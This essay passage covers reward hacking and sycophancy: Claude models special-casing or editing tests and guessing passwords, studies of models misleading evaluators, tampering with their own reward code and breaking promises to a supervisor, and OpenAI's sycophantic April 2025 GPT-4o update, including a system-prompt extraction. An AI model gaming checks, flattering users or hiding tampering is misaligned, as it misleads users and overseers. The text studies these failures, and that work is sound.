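The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote programs that simply returned the values the tests expected when it worked as a coding agent. It also sometimes changed the tests to match its code's output. It typically did this after several failed attempts to find a general solution, particularly when the tests conflicted or unusual inputs were hard to handle.

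User testing missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use, and Anthropic noticed it during its own evaluations. To catch it, someone had to run the model on difficult tasks and look at how it had passed, even though the failure was in code.

Anthropic's September 2026 figures for cheating during training are low. Another Claude model looked for episodes in which the model being trained sought answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and judged whether the attempt had earned reward. On a large group of coding environments, this happened in about 0.06% of episodes for Claude Mythos 5.1, against 0.12% to 0.44% for the earlier models it was compared with, which went back to Claude Opus 4.6. The figures don't include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and measure a somewhat different kind of cheating, so they can't show how far the rate has fallen since early 2025.

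Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. On the environments that Claude Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, the monitor flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, with Claude Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Some of these attempts may have been innocent, since Anthropic notes that whether one is bad often depends on the context. Even so, the low rate of rewarded cheating is due in large part to checks that stop cheating from being rewarded, and a model can still try to cheat when the checks are weaker.

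Models also cheat more when there is no honest way to succeed. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20% of the time when prompted not to. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time without that prompt and 37.5% with it, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results.

Some tampering is hard to recognise. Anthropic trains its models to operate a computer through the screen, as a person would. Some of these training tasks began at a login page without giving the model a password, and training rewarded models that guessed one, such as "admin123". Anthropic then built an evaluation to test whether models had learned to guess credentials in other tasks too. Every production Claude model it tested tried to do so in every run, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks in about 20% of its runs.

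The monitoring models often failed to identify whether an action in these environments was a hack, because each task had so many possible solutions. Anthropic audited all of its computer-use environments, found that about half encouraged hacking or allowed it, and temporarily removed those from future training. It had tested new environments for opportunities to hack beforehand, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find them.

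### When a person in a hurry is the check

These cases suggest that how easy reward hacking is to spot depends more on the available check than on whether the subject is code or conversation. Wen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they studied both with the same kind of check, a person with a few minutes to decide.

In the question-answering task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a difficult problem, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators could run the program and write their own tests.

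The researchers already knew which answers were correct. Several people without a time limit had settled the answers about the passages, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, earned more for correct judgements. For each task, they judged models' answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer.

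Wen and colleagues trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and tried two reward models for question answering. One learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used simple tests to imitate one. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

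After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. The table shows the effect on the evaluators, and its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
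| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators in one of the question-answering conditions gave wrong verdicts more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF than before, so they had not become careless. The wrong answers had become harder to fault. The models supported them with more convincing invented evidence or with quotations picked from the passage, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Wrong programs became more complicated, so evaluators relied on running their own tests, which the programs often passed.

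In one example, the model wrote a faulty program for the same problem before and after RLHF. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but contained an error that an evaluator could easily find. The later program passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote, so it looked better to a person with ten minutes to check it.

When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

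The full set of tests would have rejected the programs that fooled the students. Similarly, several people with as much time as they needed could reject an argument that fooled a reader in three minutes. An error in code is easy to catch only while someone has a better check than the one used to train the model.

The study examined persuasive mistakes and did not test sycophancy directly. The evaluators had not told the model what they believed, and they had no emotional stake in the answer. A user who hopes to hear that a plan is good is presumably less likely to catch an error than a stranger paid to find it, but the later experiments on how people rate sycophantic advice are better evidence on that point.

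### Whether the two share a cause inside the model

Flattery and test tampering can win reward in similar ways without having the same cause inside the model. A model might learn them as separate habits, each reinforced where it earns reward. Or it might learn something more general, such as predicting what its grader will reward and producing it. If so, training against flattery might also reduce tampering, and a model that seemed honest might be honest only when it predicted that a grader would reward honesty.

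In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues looked for a link between sycophancy and tampering. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattery, such as echoing a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests so that the edit would go unnoticed. A comparison model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

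Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it, which suggests some connection between the behaviours. However, the researchers had designed every task to be gamed and gave the model a private space to reason in. The model had also practised altering checklists, which is much closer to tampering than flattery is, so the result can't show that flattery alone leads to tampering. Even under these conditions, tampering was rare.

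Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly, because a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to do the task properly whenever the grader rewards proper work. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed the grader rewards.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. None of the documents described how a model should respond. If each copy then used the grader's preferred marks in its code, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of users'.

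The researchers applied this method to four successive stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more strongly with the grader at later stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set those other parties against each other.

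Another test had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late-stage copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. For early-stage copies, the figures were 40% and 24%. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

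The two Redwood models that had learned to edit test files give the most direct evidence of a general tendency. In a test of coding style, Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's choices shifted towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the test-editing version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned more than how to edit tests, although the effect in Kimi was much smaller.

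None of this shows that ordinary flattery has the same source. The experiments used coding tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues themselves suggest that a model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in chat, yet reason about graders when it works as an agent. Anthropic's monitoring is consistent with that. At the start of reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes. In training environments concerned with alignment, helpfulness and honesty, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. (These figures count only what the model wrote down, and a model can take a grader into account without mentioning it.)

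Through the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, a model can also learn to flatter without any concept of a grader.

The experiments also put the grader's preferences in conflict with the user's, whereas users themselves grade a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings. An observer who sees such a chatbot flatter someone can't tell whether it has learned to please the person or to earn the rating. Højmark and colleagues' method could, in principle, distinguish the two. A researcher could train one copy of a chatbot on documents in which graders reward blunt correction while users enjoy agreement, train another on the reverse, and check whether flattery matches what the graders reward or what the users enjoy.

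## How the April 2025 GPT-4o update was trained, approved and withdrawn

OpenAI trained the April update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The company had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by its own count, made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. By April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was the default model.

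OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, is short and general, while the post of 2 May describes the training and the checks before launch. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts agree on most points but differ over how clearly staff had identified the problem before launch.

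### What went into the training

OpenAI's engineers usually make many small adjustments to the training process, test them separately, and combine them into a single model that they then evaluate for launch. For the April update, the adjustments included better use of user feedback, changes to memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI wrote on 2 May that, in its "early assessment", the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

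The feedback adjustment added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to want this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

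A new signal can weaken an old one simply by reducing its share of the total. The illustrative example from earlier, in which a thumbs-up signal has weight w, shows how several harmless-looking changes could add up. Suppose that w starts at 0.3 and that three separate changes each raise it by 0.05. At β = 10, any one of them alone takes the rate of agreement with the false belief from 14% to 21%, which is still below the base model's 30%. All three together take it to 41%. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would find that each version corrected the belief more often than the base model did, and might not expect the combination to do the opposite. (OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights.)

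Each change may also have looked good simply because OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. A change could have made the model more sycophantic and still improved every score the engineers were watching.

It is less clear how new the use of ratings was. The first post says OpenAI generally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to train its models, while the second describes an additional signal introduced with this update. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. So the April update probably increased the influence of users' approval on a model that already depended on it. If so, returning to the previous version would remove the new signal but not the effects of earlier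 training.

OpenAI seems to have been more certain of the cause internally than the phrase "early assessment" suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined what had gone into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. VentureBeat reports that she said the sycophancy was unintended and acknowledged that giving too much weight to short-term feedback was a mistake.

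None of these accounts describes retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would be the most direct test of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible main cause and fits both the theory and Meta's experiment with hearts, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the increase in sycophancy it caused.

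### What the checks showed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update, with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested those with some users. One version, which staff called HH, did best with users and became the April update.

The first kind of check is offline evaluation, which runs a model on prepared prompts without involving users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including on behaviour, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying emotionally on models, but that work was not yet part of the process.

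This gap was odd because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already had a section instructing them not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI also would not have had to invent a test from scratch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public data sets for measuring sycophancy.

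Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. Overgenerous feedback on an ordinary user's business plan would not count as that kind of harm. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

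The A/B tests gave the most encouraging results. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

However, counting thumbs-ups was a poor way to check a model trained to earn them, much as rerunning the visible tests would be a poor way to check the fake compiler. The side-by-side comparisons had the same weakness if OpenAI also used such comparisons in training, as the Wall Street Journal's sources say it did.

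The rate at which people came back to ChatGPT each day or week was a more independent measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and this rate had become important to Turley's team. But people may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, and the return rate does not show which.

HH's success on this measure also complicates OpenAI's first explanation. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would put more weight on long-term satisfaction. Returning every day is a longer-term sign of satisfaction than giving a thumbs-up, yet HH did well on both. Users might have tired of the flattery after a few months, in which case a longer trial would have revealed the problem. But some might have kept enjoying it, and a measure of their satisfaction would then have rewarded it too.

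### The warning from people who used the model

As a last check before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge, without giving a score, whether its answers seem helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them partly to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss.

Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It adds that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

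The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate. Over-the-top validation is partly a matter of tone, so a tester who complained about tone and style could have been describing sycophancy. The Slack channel may also have been separate from the formal results of hands-on testing, and could have been one of the discussions that OpenAI mentions. The timing is also uncertain because Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before they describe the launch decision but do not date it.

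If the channel did come first, OpenAI's statement is narrowly true but misleading, because readers would conclude that testers were only vaguely uneasy when the team responsible for the model's tone had already named the fault and started discussing it. Even by OpenAI's own account, the people best placed to warn the company had done so.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because a few expert testers had subjective objections, even though its evaluations were good and users liked it. OpenAI launched it, and says it did so because of the positive signals from users. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measurements missed.

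This decision is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight, because testers presumably often feel that something is slightly off about a new model, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. But the testers' judgement was the only check that didn't depend on a prepared test or users' approval. When it conflicted with the other results, OpenAI could have looked for the reason before launch, for instance by writing a few dozen bad business plans and counting how many the model praised.

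As background to the launch, Georgetown Law cites a year of departures from OpenAI's safety teams and a Financial Times report that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Those changes may have contributed, but neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times investigation attributes the failure to rushed testing. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that more time could have improved, and it overruled the check that did work because it trusted other evidence more. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, which Georgetown Law lists as an open question.

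### What users received

OpenAI's (2025) release notes for 25 April mentioned changes to when GPT-4o saved memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. They also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The notes gave no indication that the model would praise users much more freely.

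Users soon began testing how far the praise would go. In an exchange that To Vima quotes, an X user asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that "you might actually be closer to that than you realize" and cited the user's thoughtful questions as evidence.

Another reply was as overt in its praise as the first, but more worrying because it endorsed a decision that could put someone in danger. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT responded, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

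A third reply was much milder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea "has potential". Those words look sycophantic only because the idea is so obviously bad. A user with a plausible but unprofitable idea could have received the same reply without suspecting anything.

Users chose these replies because they were striking, and some users were deliberately baiting the model, so the replies cannot show how often it behaved this way. OpenAI gave no rate in its posts, but it confirmed that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Most of these are forms of social sycophancy, and a person might not recognise them as a software fault during an argument or a crisis.

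### The withdrawal

To remove the behaviour, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, because it could do that within hours, and then replaced the model.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors use and feedback, decides to withdraw the update, and changes the system prompt late on Sunday night |
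| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The previous version is back for free users first, and OpenAI publishes its short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April he had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering excessively), and by 28 April he was calling it "too sycophant-y and annoying". In a 29 April post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), he said that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully finish for paying users later that day.

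The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from users, that the developer places before every conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt before and after Sunday night's change. The software developer Simon Willison compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025).

The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of the conversation and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new prompt replaced this with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and show professionalism and "grounded honesty".

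OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's phrase about matching the user's vibe did not cause the sycophancy, according to a correction Willison later added. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The old wording had seemed to be the cause for a day or two, since a model told to match the user's vibe might well start agreeing with the user. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an "antidote". The new wording was a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model.

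This is consistent with OpenAI's account of the training. If the model had behaved acceptably with the old instruction in place, something else must have changed, although the instruction could still have made the new model's behaviour worse. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that prompting alone could not easily fix a model that training had made sycophantic, because the tendency is then in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jang similarly called system prompts too blunt a tool for teaching a model how to disagree gracefully.

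Telling a model not to flatter people carries another risk. Goldman reports that Adler warned a developer may end up teaching it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". As with the imperfect detector described earlier, overt sycophancy could fall while the subtle kind remains. No published result shows whether Sunday's prompt had this effect, and the prompt was in use with the April update for only a day or two.

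### Which version came back

OpenAI said it had returned to "the previous GPT-4o version" but did not name it, and reports disagree about which version it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. The education company DeepLearning.AI identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024, in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

OpenAI almost certainly went back to the March version of GPT-4o. Its release notes list updates to the model on 29 January and 27 March 2025, so the November version was no longer the previous one by the end of April. The notes list no other new version between 27 March and 25 April, and OpenAI wrote in the 29 April entry that it had reverted only "the most recent update". The Wall Street Journal also reported that the company went back to a version from March.

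The confusion may have come from how OpenAI names its models for outside developers. Some versions get a permanent name that includes a date, as the November one did. The March version was available to developers only as chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that always points to the newest model, and OpenAI was still planning to give it a dated name. Someone looking for the last dated version before April could easily have chosen the November one.

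The difference matters because the November version came before two rounds of changes, and the March version came after them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. But Altman's complaint about sycophancy that weekend was about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version. OpenAI had therefore replaced its most sycophantic model with an earlier one that its chief executive also considered too sycophantic. A later section covers what happened to that earlier model.

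### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to formally treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, as it already did with other safety risks. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. This addresses the mistake in April, when OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight than testers' doubts.

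OpenAI made several other promises in its two posts:

- to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and to improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
- to give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- to let some users volunteer for an "alpha" test and comment on a model before release
- to measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- to announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations
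- to revise training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback
- to let users choose among several default personalities and adjust the model's behaviour during a conversation

Some of these measures would do more than others to catch sycophancy. A dedicated evaluation adds a check that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased. Volunteers in an alpha test might explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but they could enjoy flattery just as the A/B testers did. Letting users choose a personality would help those who dislike effusive answers, but those who like flattery could choose the most flattering one.

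Outsiders can check only a few of the promises directly. They can see whether OpenAI publishes fuller release notes, but companies normally decide in private whether to block a launch. OpenAI also did not say how serious a tester's doubts would have to be to stop a launch, or who would make the final decision. The later discussion of how developers look for sycophancy covers how far the company has kept its promises.

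The blocking rule also depends on someone noticing a problem. Testers noticed one with HH because its language was effusive. They might not have reported any doubts about a model that endorsed the same bad plans in its usual tone.

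## Why the April update was noticed and reversed within days

OpenAI released the April update even though its testers had doubts about it, then changed course. The whole episode lasted about three and a half days, according to *Sycophancy and the art of the model* by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025).

Goedecke writes in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for their sycophancy for months before April. Goedecke had already advised users to pretend that someone else had written their work, so that the model wouldn't overpraise it. Those complaints did not lead OpenAI to withdraw a model, so explaining the quick withdrawal in April means explaining both why so many people noticed the flattery and why OpenAI was able and willing to act.

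### What made the flattery easy to notice

The change was sudden, so regular ChatGPT users could compare its answers with those of the week before. If OpenAI had spread the same increase in flattery evenly over GPT-4o's five major updates, each step would have been harder to see, and people who started using ChatGPT along the way would have taken its tone at the time as normal.

The flattery was also obvious from a single reply. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* quotes a user who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT told them, "you just said something deep as hell without flinching."

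Other flattery only becomes obvious when people compare replies. Goedecke notes that when users asked GPT-4o to estimate their IQ, it always answered 130 or 135. Only about 2% of people score 130 or more, so nearly all of those estimates must have been too high, but a user who saw only their own couldn't rule out that it was right. The pattern came to light because many people could ask the same question and compare the answers, which few people can do with advice about their marriage.

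Personalisation makes comparison harder still, because ChatGPT's memory can lead it to give two people different answers to the same question. Lambert points out that to test this properly, OpenAI would have to invent users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible. Ordinary users have the same difficulty, because someone whose chatbot has learned to flatter them can't check its answers by comparing them with another user's.

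In April, many users asked ChatGPT questions to which they already knew the right response. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Anyone who saw a screenshot could tell the answer was terrible. These prompts worked much like the hidden tests that researchers use for code, because the user had decided what a good answer would be before the model replied, which people who sincerely want advice usually can't do.

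The people who complained were also unusually well placed to do so. Many knew how chatbots normally write, had large audiences online and could investigate the fault themselves, as Willison did by comparing the system prompts. They may not have been typical users, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, while the people in its A/B tests had liked it. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* (2025) calls it concerning that many users seemed to enjoy the flattery.

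Goedecke goes further and argues that the backlash arose because the update flattered users too heavily and broke the illusion, at least for engineers who knew AI well, rather than because users dislike sycophancy. On this view, subtler flattery would have met with less protest. Goedecke presents no data on how ordinary users felt and acknowledges that only OpenAI knows how popular the personality was, but the A/B results are consistent with this explanation.

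These conditions occurred together in a single episode, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The A/B tests suggest that obvious praise was not enough on its own to get the update noticed and reversed, since participants saw the same model and rated it well. OpenAI later conceded that the tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how sycophantic the model was.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, by comparison, Altman and other OpenAI leaders got an influx of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour. OpenAI did not withdraw a model in response. The senders were delighted with their conversations, and a screenshot of one reply might not have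 shown a stranger what was wrong.

### What happens when users don't see the flattery

The number of users also mattered, because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and even a rare reaction could produce many posts. Suppose one user in 10,000 complains publicly about flattery. A full release would produce 50,000 complaints, while an A/B test with 50,000 participants would produce five, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary grumbling.

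That figure depends on people recognising the flattery. To see how much, imagine that each of the 500 million users receives one flattering answer in a week. One in ten recognises it as flattery, and one in 1,000 of those people complains publicly, which again makes 50,000 complaints. Everyone else takes the praise as sincere, and one in 1,000 of them gives a thumbs-up that an honest answer would not have earned. Then suppose that OpenAI replaces these answers with equally misleading ones that nobody recognises as flattery. (All the rates are invented.)

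| | Overt flattery | Flattery nobody recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Users who recognise it | 50 million | 0 |
| Public complaints | 50,000 | 0 |
| Users who take it as sincere | 450 million | 500 million |
| Extra thumbs-up | 450,000 | 500,000 |

The complaints disappear and the approvals rise by 50,000. The 50 million people who recognised the overt flattery used to produce complaints, and now they produce approvals. A company watching both figures would conclude that it had fixed the problem and pleased more people, even though its answers were just as misleading.

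Ratings favour the flattering answers in both columns, as OpenAI's A/B tests did in April. Only complaints count against overt flattery, and users make fewer of them as the flattery becomes harder to recognise. Even if one user in 1,000 still recognised it, half a billion users would make 500 complaints and give almost 500,000 extra approvals.

The calculation leaves out people who discover the problem later. If someone opens a cafe on a chatbot's advice and it fails, they may blame the location or their own inexperience, and OpenAI would have no reason to connect the failure with a conversation from the previous year. Goedecke suggests that disappointment could even increase use. A person whose supposedly groundbreaking blog post gets no readers may go back to the chatbot for comfort, and the company would count the visit as a sign of satisfaction.

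Users can also complain about honesty. Goedecke quotes a post by Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive, about the early development of a memory feature. The developers had planned to let users see and edit the profiles the system kept of them. But people were "ridiculously sensitive" to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid the profiles. Parakhin said this sensitivity also led to the training that made models extremely sycophantic. OpenAI did not mention this in its own explanations, so the post is weak evidence about the cause of the April update. Still, it shows how a company can make its product less candid by responding promptly to feedback.

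### What made the update easy to reverse

OpenAI could act quickly partly because it had another model ready. Its engineers could restore the March version without training anything.

Restoring an earlier version works well only if the latest update introduced the fault. If sycophancy has built up over several updates that also improved the model in other ways, a developer can remove it only by giving up some of those improvements or training a new model. OpenAI faced this choice on a small scale when it kept the March version's improvements along with its milder sycophancy.

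OpenAI also controlled every copy of the model. People use ChatGPT over the internet rather than running the model on their own computers, so the company could replace it for everyone, including those who enjoyed the flattery. Meta, by contrast, has published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. If a developer found a similar fault in a model released this way, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't recall the copies people already had.

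OpenAI still needed a reason to use that control, because withdrawing the April update meant losing the increase in usage it had brought. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode "an embarrassing reputational stumble". On the Monday after the release, the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room, and Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly."

The most likely explanation is that the damage to OpenAI's reputation outweighed the increase in usage, although no published account describes the company making that comparison. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. Its 2 May post acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional reliance.

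Lambert describes the episode as an error in training and evaluation, but reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. After talking to leading people who train model behaviour at several companies, Lambert concluded that increasing user retention was not "remotely on their radar".

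This is hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT product team's attention to how often users returned. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Both accounts could be right if the researchers who train models care little about retention and the managers who choose which model to launch care more.

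A company needs a reason to withdraw a popular model, whether or not it intended the flattery. Subtler sycophancy could increase use just as much without the embarrassment. OpenAI could still have withdrawn such a model, but it would have had less reason to.

### The case that release and repair work

The episode can be read as evidence that a company can release a model, listen to its users and fix the problems they find. OpenAI made a version of this argument on 2 May, when it wrote that evaluations would not catch everything and that, for issues such as changes in tone or style, "real-world use helps us spot problems". OpenAI called these issues "more subtle", but sycophancy in tone and style is the kind users can see, so the argument is strongest for that kind.

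Lambert gives several reasons to think companies need this feedback. Lambert estimates that a release review like OpenAI's involves hundreds of signals, yet OpenAI couldn't measure the one that showed the model was weird. Developers know so little about how a model will behave that Lambert finds it impressive such failures don't happen more often. Many people at leading AI companies also use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so they may not see what the average user sees.

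If so, the main fault was a gap in measurement, which a company can close once it knows about it. Lambert writes that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had expanded its evaluations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the update failed, the company concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy and had to speed up the work already under way. Lambert also credits OpenAI with publishing its Model Spec, which let critics call the behaviour a failure by the company's own standard.

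Companies may also have a commercial reason to fix faults like sycophancy, because a model that people can trust should be a better product. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in the newsletter *AI #114: Liars, Sycophants and Cheaters*, grouped GPT-4o's flattery with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on tests and the false statements of OpenAI's o3, and argued that all three models were much less useful than they would be if people could trust them.

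Customers will reward the better product only if they can tell it is better. A programmer soon learns to distrust a model that fakes test results, because the program breaks, but someone who receives flattering advice may keep trusting the model that gave it. Mowshowitz described the three models' faults as "indicative of much bigger problems down the line."

### The case that they work only on visible failures

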